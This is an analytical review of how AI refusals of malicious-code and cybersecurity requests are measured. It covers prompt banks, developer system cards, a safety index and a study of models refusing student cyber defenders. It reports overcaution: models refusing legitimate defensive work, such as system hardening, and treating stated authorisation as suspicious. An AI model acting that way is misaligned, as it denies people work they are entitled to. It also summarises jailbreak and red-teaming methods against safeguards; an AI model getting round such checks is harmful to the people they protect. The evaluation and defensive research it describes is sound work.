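The second bank is larger, but it is a worse source of requests that a model ought to refuse. It includes 1,377 requests from Scam2Prompt, a project that looked for ordinary programming requests that lead models to write code containing links to scam websites. The judges classed 971 of these as code, about a fifth of all the code requests in the bank. A person who sends one may just want a working program, and the right response is to write it without the scam link. If a tester counts refusals across the whole bank, a model that does this will appear less safe than one that refuses.

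Another 1,993 code requests come from ASTRA, a project that tests programming assistants automatically. Many describe a professional setting, such as a security test or a compliance audit. ASTRA's creators regard the intent behind the requests as malicious, but that intent isn't visible to a model, and under Claude's constitution a plausible professional reason can count in the user's favour. The first bank is smaller but easier to interpret.

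### Thirteen earlier collections and their refusal rates

Young and Moody also reviewed thirteen public collections from 2023 to 2025 that test whether models refuse to write malicious code. These include the source collections for their banks, as well as Meta's CyberSecEval tests and several sets for coding agents. None of the thirteen came with a multi-rater agreement statistic, such as Fleiss' kappa, for the labels that record whether a model's answer was a refusal.

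RedCode and Scam2Prompt had reasons to do without a check by people. RedCode ran the agents' code in an isolated environment and checked what happened, and Scam2Prompt looked up web addresses in databases of known scams. MalwareBench came closest to a check by people. Three annotators labelled 300 answers, and GPT-4o matched their labels about 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. With error rates like these, replacing the judge could shift a model's refusal rate by several points even if every answer stayed the same.

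The two prompt banks don't fill this gap. Their kappa figures measure agreement on whether a request asks for code or knowledge, and the banks contain no answers from the models under test. Deciding whether an answer is a refusal is a separate task and may well be harder. The disagreement over Qwen's behaviour arose when judges graded answers. Young and Moody nonetheless cite their first bank as an example of reporting kappa alongside refusal rates. A study that uses the bank would still need a second agreement figure for its refusal labels.

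The original results for the three malware and cybersecurity collections are now of historical interest only, since they describe models from 2025 or earlier:

| Collection | Models tested | Original result |
|---|---|---|
| RMCBench (2024) | 11 | Refused 28.71% of all requests |
| MalwareBench (2025) | 29 | Refused 60.93% of plain requests and 39.92% after jailbreak rewording |
| CySecBench (2025) | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Jailbreak succeeded 65.4%, 88.4% and 17.4% of the time |

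RMCBench's average refusal rate combines two different tasks. Models refused 40.36% of requests that described the malware in words but only 11.52% of those that supplied code to complete or translate. OpenAI's transformation exception distinguishes translating what a user pastes in from filling in what is missing. The older models apparently either did not make this distinction or applied it very permissively.

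The judges classed every request from RMCBench and MalwareBench as code, so a different mix of code and knowledge can't explain why models refused about 40% of RMCBench's written requests but 61% of MalwareBench's plain ones. The two teams tested different models, wrote different requests and graded answers differently. CySecBench's figures aren't refusal rates, and they come from a sample of its collection together with AdvBench.

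The collections also emphasise different kinds of malware. Spyware, ransomware and remote-access tools are common, while attacks on firmware (the software built into devices) and on software suppliers are rare. A model could therefore refuse nearly every request in these tests and still help with attacks they hardly cover.

### The gap among thirteen coding models

The distinction between code and knowledge looks most important in a study of thirteen coding models that Young and Moody describe only briefly. The models refused nearly all knowledge requests but substantially fewer code requests, and the gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The models therefore differed mainly in how they treated code. For example, if a model refused 98% of knowledge requests, a gap of 4.5 points would mean it refused 93.5% of code requests, and a gap of 71.8 points would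 mean it refused only 26.2%.

The paper on the first bank lists the study as a manuscript in preparation, and no published version had appeared by early December 2026. The review gives the range but doesn't name the models, list their individual rates or explain how the researchers graded the answers. Any conclusion from the study has to be provisional.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two groups of requests differ in more than whether they ask for a program. All 388 knowledge requests in the first bank come from AdvBench, but more than 90% of the code requests come from the three specialised collections.

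They differ in subject, for one thing. AdvBench covers fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware. A coding model might refuse to plan a terrorist attack but agree to write a network scanner because it treats terrorism as forbidden and networking as ordinary work. It might answer a question about network scanning just as readily, in which case the difference in refusals would come from the subject and not from whether the answer was code or explanation.

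AdvBench is also unusually well known. Its creators reported in 2023 that safety-trained models already refused close to 100% of its requests when nobody tried to jailbreak them, and developers have since had years to train on AdvBench or similar requests. Nobody has established whether the developers of the thirteen models did so, but near-perfect refusal on it is weak evidence of how a model would respond to an unfamiliar question about malware.

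Young and Moody already have what they need to check this. The first bank also contains 129 code requests from AdvBench, which they included so that researchers could compare code and knowledge requests within one collection. Suppose a model refused 97% of AdvBench's knowledge requests, 95% of its code requests and 40% of the code requests from elsewhere. Asking for code would then explain very little of the gap. If the model refused only 40% of AdvBench's code requests too, familiarity with the collection would be a much weaker explanation. With 129 requests, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, which is easily small enough to detect a 50-point gap.

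The 1,118 CySecBench knowledge requests in the second bank would allow an even better test. The judges also found 702 code requests in CySecBench, so a researcher could compare refusals of code and knowledge entirely within cybersecurity. The judges disagreed most on CySecBench, but the bank records every vote, so the researcher could use only the unanimous cases.

Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that the models refused the less dangerous requests more often, because the judges' definition of knowledge includes detailed plans and step-by-step instructions for serious crimes. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should refuse most such requests, and Claude's constitution would often lead to the same result, so refusing nearly all of them is close to what the written rules require. The low refusal rates for code are harder to defend, at least for requests that plainly ask for ransomware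 or spyware. Refusing only about a quarter of those falls well short of either company's rules.

### Consistent labels and dangerous answers

Two panels of judges with mostly different members put nearly all of the shared requests in the same groups. This is good evidence that language models can apply the distinction consistently, and it is enough agreement to report refusal rates for code and knowledge separately.

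The judges agreed on whether the expected output was a program or text, which does not show that code requests are more dangerous. Their instructions described code requests as asking for "weapons", but did not require them to assess danger. A classroom program that records key presses only in its own window would count as code, while a complete malware design in plain English or a paragraph identifying an unknown flaw in a widely used web server would count as knowledge.

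The labels measure something real, as the researchers argue from the labels' stability, but it is the form of the requested output. Neither bank includes a test of whether form tracks danger. Such a test would measure uplift by giving people with similar skills either a program or an explanation on the same subject and comparing how much further each group got.

The labels also lack a human check. Language models learn from much of the same text, so judges from different companies could still share a mistake. Young and Moody cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's ratings of conversational safety had a correlation of 0.59 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.51 for the median human annotator. In the first paper they use these figures to support relying on model judges, but in their review they mention only the 0.59, as a warning that model judges can diverge from people. Telling a program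 from an explanation is probably easier than rating safety, but a few hundred labels from human readers would show whether the judges do it accurately. The researchers plan such a check with 300 requests.

Each label also applies to a single message. A user can ask for an explanation first and for a program based on it in the next message, or paste the explanation into another assistant and ask for the code. The first request would still count as knowledge in the banks, even if the conversation ended with working malware.

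### Should coding models meet a higher bar?

In presenting the second bank, the researchers argue that coding models should meet a stricter refusal standard than general chat models because a coding model's mistake can give the user working malware instead of text.

This is persuasive for clearly malicious requests, and even more so for coding agents, which can test and repair a program until it works. The 2025 paper on JAWS-Bench, one of the thirteen collections, reports that attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when a model ran as a coding agent as when it only answered a prompt.

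But the argument depends on a division between coding models and chat models that has largely disappeared. General assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT also write software, so a user who can't get ransomware from a specialised model can ask one of them. If working code is the danger, any model asked for working malicious code should be held to the higher standard.

A higher bar could also mean refusing ambiguous requests more readily, which would be much harder to justify. Programmers and security professionals probably make up a larger share of a coding model's users than of a chat model's, so more of the ambiguous requests it receives would come from people with good reasons. Measuring how many of those people a stricter model would turn away requires a test for over-refusal, which the prompt banks don't provide.

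A model's ability is a better reason to hold it to a stricter standard than its specialisation in code. RedCode tested nineteen models in 2024 and found that more capable ones, such as GPT-4, produced more sophisticated and effective harmful software. GPT-4 was a general-purpose model, so a stricter standard only for coding models would not have covered it.

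## How developers and outside evaluators test the line

A model that refuses every request in a prompt bank may be careful, or it may be useless to anyone who works on security. In 2024, researchers at Meta tried to tell the two apart with CyberSecEval 2, the first test to score over-refusal in cybersecurity. They gave models harmless requests that sound like preparations for an attack and counted how many each model declined:

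false refusal rate = harmless requests refused / harmless requests asked

A borderline request might come from an administrator who wants a script that lists every machine on the office network and the services each one runs. Many of the models that Meta tested answered most of the borderline requests while still refusing most of the harmful ones. Those models are long out of date, but testers still use the measure. PurpCode's 750 harmless requests came from Meta's collection.

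A false refusal rate depends on how close the harmless test requests are to the line. Hardly any model would refuse to write a password-strength checker, but many would refuse to write an exploit for someone's own test server, so the same model could score 1% on one set of requests and 40% on another. The rate also depends on whose rules define "harmless". An outside tester might reasonably count scanning a company's public web servers as harmless, while Anthropic's July rules for Fable 5 allow its classifiers to block that request. The tester would then record a block as an error, even though Anthropic intended it as part of the safety margin.

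### Malicious, dual-use and benign coding requests at Anthropic

Anthropic tests whether Claude refuses malicious coding requests and helps with dual-use and benign security tasks when it works as an agent, running commands and editing files as well as answering questions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did, and continued to help with the rest. It also reports that the earlier Mythos 5 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety.

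These results are for Mythos, so Fable 5.1 customers may run into blocks on dual-use work that the model itself would have done.

In cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Evaluators need both scores because the first alone would suggest that Sonnet 5 is better at recognising malware, when part of the change may be that it refuses more readily.

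Sonnet 5 also tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation, for instance by asking what a program is for before starting it. Anthropic counts this as an improvement. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse, so a grader applying OpenAI's rules might give the same question a lower score. Scores from the two companies would be hard to compare even if both used the same requests.

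In tests on claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt (standing text placed before every conversation) improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled these requests better with such instructions than through the API without a system prompt. A developer who builds a coding tool on the API without a system prompt may therefore get a less cautious assistant than the one on claude.ai.

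### OpenAI's move from grading answers to grading actions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested the model for disallowed content using conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. The main metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policy forbids, so an empty answer would pass.

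GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well on these tests as GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model. But OpenAI didn't believe that the tests reflected the real-world risk of a model built for coding. The tests were run in a chat, whereas people use Codex for long programming tasks in which it writes and runs software. A good chat score is some evidence of how such a model explains malware, but much weaker evidence of whether it will build any.

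Seven months later, the tests for GPT-6 Astra covered more of that work. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, its highest level, for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI scores each test run for cybersecurity safety, from 0 for clearly disallowed behaviour to 1 for safe, allowed behaviour. The runs come from three sources of real chats and five sets of simulated environments in which the model acts as an agent. Three of those sets are new and start from records of real cybersecurity work. OpenAI considers them much more realistic than its earlier environments, which were fully invented.

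An agent that refuses in words may still have taken a harmful step. It may also fail to recognise an attack made up of operations that each look legitimate. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine coding agents on about 2,200 requests that would enable malicious activity but never stated a bad purpose. A guardrail that checked every step caught significantly more of the harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse at the start, though it still missed a non-trivial share. Having the agent think through its likely actions and their consequences before acting achieved a meaningful part of the same improvement.

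Xu and colleagues also found that safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so a good overall score could hide that an agent is unsafe in one area. Model judges confirmed that the requests were harmful, but that label is open to some doubt because a defender could have innocent reasons to send a request with no stated purpose. A guardrail that caught all 2,200 requests might also stop a lot of legitimate work.

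OpenAI runs its main tests of model behaviour without the monitors used in the finished product. In the product, a fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity. A second model then assigns Astra's response to a category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For users without verified access, the restricted categories include large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits, which use several flaws in sequence. Both categories depend on the activity and its scale, so a response can be blocked even if it contains only prose.

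### Reading the jailbreak scores

OpenAI also measures how often its models refuse when someone is actively trying to get around their training. For cybersecurity, the results in the Astra system card are:

| Model | Share of cyber jailbreak attempts resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% |

The jump from 59% to 91.5% that OpenAI highlighted when it launched Astra comes partly from how the company chose the prompts. Automated attackers generated them to beat earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on a random 10% of possible attacks. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, the first will score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's prompts aren't that one-sided, since the older models resisted more than half, but the selection still favours the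 newer models. The same bias affects OpenAI's disallowed-content tests, which it built around cases its existing models handled badly.

A model may learn to recognise only the attacks it trained on, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra's high score is therefore reasonable evidence that it learned something more general. Still, cybersecurity was Astra's weakest of the five categories tested, which also included biology and violence, whereas it had been the two older models' strongest.

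GPT-6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest of the GPT-6 models, resisted more cyber attacks in jailbreak tests than the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Jailbreak tests contain no legitimate requests, so they can't show whether Luna is better at resisting attacks or refuses more requests of every kind.

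A persistent attacker can also try more than once. In another test, OpenAI's automated attackers hold conversations with the model and adjust to its replies, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every attempt. This is much harder than achieving a high average success rate. If a model resisted 99% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

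### One set of tasks at two levels of access

OpenAI's most informative cybersecurity figures come from running its models on defenders' tasks, once with ordinary access and once with Daybreak Blue, a form of verified access. A higher percentage means the model completed more of the work.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
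| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. A refusal rate means little without the access level, since Astra completed almost no exploit tasks for an ordinary user and almost all of them for a verified one.

They also make it possible to tell whether a model failed because a safeguard stopped it or because the task was too difficult. Since Astra completed 92% of the exploit tasks with verified access, safeguards must account for most of its failures without that access. The cause is less clear in OpenAI's other result, where Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI sees this as consistent with blocking work outside the programme's purpose, which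 is plausible for a model this capable, but the figure alone doesn't rule out that some of the tasks were too hard.

### What red-teamers look for

Fixed test sets can only include attacks that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes asking expert organisations to try to bypass all of its defences together, as a determined and well-resourced attacker would. This approach tests the product people use, including its classifiers and monitors, and can expose gaps between safeguards that each work well alone.

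Four private companies did this kind of testing for Astra. OpenAI gave them an interface that showed the stage at which a safeguard blocked a request, so they could search for weak points far more systematically than an ordinary user. They looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model competent. Competence matters because a jailbreak can get past a model's refusals but make its work worse, and a broken exploit is of little use to an attacker.

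OpenAI measures competence with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets partial credit for steps towards an exploit and full credit for running code of its choice. Testers first try a jailbreak on a few of these flaws, then run the full set if it looks serious. The jailbreak's rating depends heavily on what it lets an attacker do, as it does on Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks.

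None of the four companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them. The automated attackers could read the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. One measured part of the search used about 200,000 hours of computing time on standard AI chips. The results cover only the attacks that were tried, and OpenAI thinks some jailbreaks that work across many requests probably exist for any model of this kind.

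Many more people look for jailbreaks once a model is released, and a severity test based on working exploits could underrate the ones they find. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, mainly got the model to identify vulnerabilities. A model can reveal a valuable vulnerability, or describe a complete malware design in plain English, without raising its ExploitBench score.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

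Buyers can't easily compare models from system cards, because each developer picks its own requests and grades the answers under its own policy. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) noted that developers reported fairly standard results for their models' capabilities, but not for their safety. The most recent attempt to fix this is an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models.

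Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces the Safety Index with results for models from many developers. It combines five tests:

- FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA are versions of existing public tests.
- AA-Safety-Adversarial is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak methods.

For each type of harm, models get both harmful and harmless requests. The final score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, and gives more weight to refusals because the harms are so serious. Suppose the score were an average in which refusals counted twice as much. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90%, and so would a model that refused 85% and answered everything harmless. The first would suit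 a public chatbot better and the second might suit a security team, so anyone choosing a model for security work needs the two rates separately.

The Index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It covers offensive cyber activity, child safety and weapons, and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it also excludes most of the difficult cases in cybersecurity. A high score suggests that a model refuses to write ransomware for a criminal but will still explain what ransomware is. It gives very little evidence of how the model treats a penetration tester who needs an exploit. Artificial Analysis has also put off testing malicious tool calls, harmful actions a model takes through other software, so the first version provides little information about coding agents.

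Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker can leave the classifiers out. The comparison is fair for judging the risk from that attacker, but it makes an open model look riskier than it would be at a bank that runs it behind its own filters.

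The company also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's interface. Two services might each stop 95% of harmful requests in different ways. In the first, the model refuses 90% and the interface blocks another 5%. In the second, the model refuses only 30% and the interface blocks another 65%. They look equally safe from outside, but the second would become far more dangerous if its filter failed or the provider turned it off for certain customers.

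### Public requests, private requests and mistaken grades

Four of the Index's five tests build on public collections, so developers may have trained on the requests or very similar ones, as with AdvBench. This can happen without cheating, because published requests spread across the web and end up in training data.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, keeps its test requests private, which makes scores harder to inflate. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes each model's results and the method behind them, but because the requests are private, outsiders can't check whether a supposedly harmful request was really harmful. They have to trust Gray Swan, which also worked with OpenAI on tests for Astra.

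Independent testing can still reveal differences that developers' own reports would not. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions by estimating the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while the other two could each be jailbroken for under $300. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 59% of attacks in OpenAI's own cybersecurity test, but OpenAI had removed the outer safeguards and used prompts written to defeat its earlier models, whereas FAR.AI tested the safeguards. A cost in dollars is easier to interpret than a percentage, although it will fall as attackers get better tools.

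Grading is also difficult, especially for partial answers. OR-Bench, the basis for one of the Index's tests, has a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, which reports results for 26 models, detects refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases. Suppose someone asks for a hidden keylogger and a model gives general advice on detecting keyloggers without saying that it can't help. The phrase detector would record an unsafe answer, even though OpenAI would probably count it as a good safe-completion. On the harmless set, a model that apologises for leaving out one detail and then answers the rest in full could count as having refused.

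A model judge can read the whole answer, though it too makes mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab keeps the original answers so that other researchers can grade them again with a model judge, which they couldn't do with only a published percentage.

### Whether any test separates code from knowledge

None of these tests reports results for code requests and knowledge requests on the same subjects side by side. Anthropic sorts its coding tests by how malicious the request is. OpenAI gives one figure for cyber jailbreaks, although it breaks down biology and violence by severity. The Safety Index sorts requests by type of harm and by whether they are harmful.

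Both developers test chat separately from agents, which comes fairly close to the distinction between explaining and writing code. But a chat user can ask for a complete program, and an agent can spend hours examining software and then write a report. The two kinds of test also cover different subjects, so a gap in scores could come from the subject, as with the thirteen coding models that Young and Moody studied.

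OpenAI's figures for defenders' tasks come closer to separating information from code. Verified users got help with 100% of requests to find and analyse flaws, which mostly produce information, and with about 90% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are code. But OpenAI groups finding flaws with patching them, which also produces code, and every task in the comparison is meant to be defensive.

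Like any combined refusal rate, Astra's 91.5% on cyber jailbreaks doesn't show how results differed by type of request. Astra might have resisted nearly all the attempts to get code and noticeably fewer of the attempts to get explanations, or the reverse.

The Safety Index already uses both harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, so it would be a good place to add the missing comparison between requests for code and requests for explanation. For keyloggers, a tester could ask for a hidden one, a classroom version that records only its own window, detailed instructions on hiding one, and a general account of how they work. Comparing refusal rates for these four kinds of request would show whether a model refused because of the danger, the word "keylogger", or the request for a program.

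## Refusals given to defenders in a student cyber competition

In March 2026, a team at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, published *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study of 2,390 requests collected from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams there defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. Because all the requests came from defenders, the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. The requests also came from people who needed an answer, whereas researchers or a language model usually write the harmless requests in over-refusal tests.

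According to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), ten teams of eight students competed that April and lost points whenever the attackers got into their machines and stole data. Two of the study's eight authors, Alex Levinson and Dan Borges, were among the attackers.

The study covers three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each conversation has one request and one answer. The researchers searched the answers automatically for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm unable to". They also used keywords to tag each request by task, by whether it contained attack vocabulary and by whether the student said they were authorised to do the work.

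### What the models refused

The program found 291 refusals, or 12.2% of the total. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more by task than by model. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents. They refused no requests about analysing logs.

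The keyword tags produced the study's best-known findings. The numbers of requests in this table are estimates worked out from the published percentages:

| Requests containing | Approximate number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| An attack word | 118 | 30.5% |
| No attack word | 2,272 | 11.2% |
| A sign of authorisation | 124 | 21.8% |
| No sign of authorisation | 2,266 | 11.6% |
| Both an attack word and a sign of authorisation | 10 | 50.0% |

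To check the program, three of the authors read 200 answers. The program had flagged half of them as refusals, but the readers counted only 35%. The researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the sample had a much higher share of flagged answers than the full collection, where the program flagged only 12.2%.

The readers and the program agreed on 80% of the sample. Together with the other two figures, this means that about 65 of the 100 flagged answers were real refusals, and so were about 5 of the 100 unflagged ones. If the same error rates held for all 2,390 answers, the true refusal rate would still be about 12%, because missed refusals would roughly cancel out false alarms. This estimate relies on only about five missed refusals, but the overall rate may well be about right even if a third of the flagged answers weren't refusals.

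The refusal rates for particular tasks are less reliable. The program counts any answer containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, and a good answer to a question about a suspicious file could easily contain that phrase. It would also count "I'm unable to log in to your server, but these commands will secure it" as a refusal. Errors like these would inflate the rates for malware analysis and system hardening more than the rate for reading logs.

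The researchers also meant to count vague, unusable advice as refusal, but none of their published search phrases would detect it. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), Campbell, the study's lead author, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and adds that unusable answers would raise the figure. This description fits the search phrases better than the paper's definition of refusal does.

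### Attack words as a trigger

The list of attack vocabulary has eleven words, including "exploit", "payload", "bypass" and "shell". Some also have innocent meanings, since a "shell" can be a computer's command line and a "dump" can be a backup copy of a database. "Malware" and "ransomware" aren't on the list, so a request that mentioned either could still count as free of attack vocabulary.

Attack vocabulary nearly tripled the refusal rate, and the researchers describe it as the dominant predictor of refusal. But only about 36 of the 291 refusals involved any of the eleven attack words, so something else must explain the other seven eighths.

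The paper also describes the requests with and without attack words as semantically equivalent, but it splits the whole collection by keyword, so the two groups differ in much more than vocabulary. A student who types "payload" is probably dealing with an attack, while one who doesn't may only want to restart a mail server. To isolate the effect of a word, researchers have to make the same request with and without it, much as some tests in biology use matched requests. The appendix introduces a rewording test for attack vocabulary but gives results only for authorisation.

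Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ran a controlled test on eight small, openly available models. They took requests that all eight had answered and added one unrelated harm-related word to each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. For one model, they also took harmless requests that it almost never refused and added the words it reacted to most strongly. Refusals rose by 37 points compared with adding neutral words. Since the task stayed the same, the added words must have caused the extra refusals.

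This makes it quite believable that vocabulary affected refusals in the competition, though not necessarily threefold. The strongest triggers in that model were sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime. Security words such as "hack" ranked high, but below those.

### Why claiming permission might backfire

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned competition, and 11.6% of the rest. Campbell's team had expected such mentions to reduce refusals.

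One explanation for this gap is that people tend to mention permission when they know a request sounds bad. Hardly anyone would mention it before asking how to read a log file. The tag is also crude. It covers "our network" and "our system", which don't imply permission, as well as the word "defender", so a request to switch off Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, would probably count as a claim of authorisation.

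The researchers tried to separate the claim of authorisation from the task by having a language model reword the requests, removing the signs of authorisation and keeping the technical content. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from 27 to 17 on about 124 requests.

Ten requests is a small number, and chance may account for some of them. Models don't always answer the same request the same way, so a refused request may succeed when sent again unchanged. The paper describes rewording the refused requests. If the researchers resubmitted only those, the number of refusals could fall but not rise. They don't report resending the original wording as a control, whereas Zhang and colleagues regenerated answers to their unaltered requests alongside the altered ones.

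In the paper's one example, a student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, in order to train competitors for a try-out. Llama refused, then gave an outline when the request was slightly reworded. The new version still mentioned a cybersecurity challenge, so it kept its innocent context. But the program is an attack tool for a training exercise, not a defence of live systems. Under Anthropic's July 2026 rules for Fable 5, it would probably count as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are meant to block. Whether Llama's refusal was a mistake therefore depends on whose rules apply.

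The researchers offer two explanations for the effect, if it is real. A justification may confirm to the model that a request is sensitive, since nobody needs permission for something harmless. Or the model may have learned to associate such justifications with jailbreaks, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. Campbell's article favours the first explanation. It also reports that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, but not when the request also contained attack words or a claim of authorisation.

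The study's highest refusal rate was 50%, for requests with both an attack word and a sign of authorisation. Either explanation could account for this rate. It is also based on about ten requests, of which the models refused five.

### When distrust makes sense

There is good reason for a model not to rely on a user's claim to be a defender. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker and someone responding to the attack can submit exactly the same malicious code, and that anyone can add a claim about their job.

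*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supposed Wikipedia security engineer who asked Claude Code to test the site's login system. Claude declined, partly because it couldn't verify the person's authorisation. Jones and colleagues consider that appropriate if the user is malicious, but they warn that a model that always declined such requests would be useless to real security testers. Asking for documents wouldn't help much, since they are easy to forge.

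Doubting a user's claim to have permission usually means ignoring it, but the study's models apparently held it against the user. That makes sense only if attackers make such claims at a higher rate than defenders do. Suppose 900 defenders and 100 attackers send similar requests. If a tenth of each group claims permission, attackers make up 10% of the claimants, the same as their share of all users, so the claim should not affect the model's response. If half of the attackers and a tenth of the defenders claim it, 50 of the 140 claimants are attackers, or about 36%. A model would then be right to be more careful with people who say they have permission.

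No one in the competition was an attacker, but the models had no way to verify that. A refusal could therefore be a sensible policy for everyone who might send a request and still be wrong for every student who sent it. The competition data can't show how often real attackers claim to be defenders. Neither Claude's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec treats a professional reason as evidence against the user.

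### Predicting refusals from meaning

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

A classifier that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, scored 0.827. One that used only the presence of attack words or signs of authorisation scored 0.572, and one that used only the task scored 0.569. Refused requests also clustered together. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

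The researchers infer from this that the models respond to a request's meaning rather than to a list of forbidden words. They think training makes the models likely to refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, and that much defensive work falls into this group. This would explain why most of the refused requests contained no attack words.

The contrast between the two scores is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A word that appears in one request out of twenty can triple the risk of refusal and still predict refusals poorly, because it doesn't help with the other nineteen. On the study's own numbers, attack vocabulary alone would score only about 0.54. Embeddings also reflect a text's words as well as its meaning, so the test compares a full description of each request with two crude tags. If the collection contains near-identical requests, which is likely when students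 are working under pressure, both the 0.827 and the clustering would look stronger than they should.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a learned boundary can spread this way. The researchers took harmful requests of the kind developers use in refusal training and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed declined 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training that mixed refusals of the harmful originals with answers to harmless requests, it declined 71.4%. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be less like the originals, the rate fell to 45.4%.

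In another of their models, the harmless requests it refused were also closer to those leftovers in its internal representations than the harmless requests it answered. So a model that learns to refuse a request can also learn to refuse others that share its ordinary wording. In cybersecurity, that wording would include terms every system administrator uses, such as servers, scripts, passwords and network settings. This could be why hardening requests did so badly in the competition, if the 43.8% is roughly correct.

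Xue and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Training their Llama model on 248 harmless examples built from the leftovers, instead of about 22,000 general ones, cut its refusal rate on school mathematics problems from 95.8% to 1%, but the success rate of harmful requests on one test rose from 1.4% to 8%.

The researchers didn't tag requests as seeking code or explanations, so their results don't show which kind the students were refused more often. One of their examples is a request to explain how a persistence mechanism (a way for malware to survive a restart) works. This is close in meaning to a request to write such malware. If the learned region covers both, a model could refuse the explanation because it resembles the code request, without weighing how much either would help an attacker.

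### The search for a repetition

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have repeated the competition study on current models. The most similar study is *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026), which names the competition study as the closest earlier work. The researchers gave four small open models 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects such as violence and crime. They made each request with no introduction, and again after an opening in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a supreme court.

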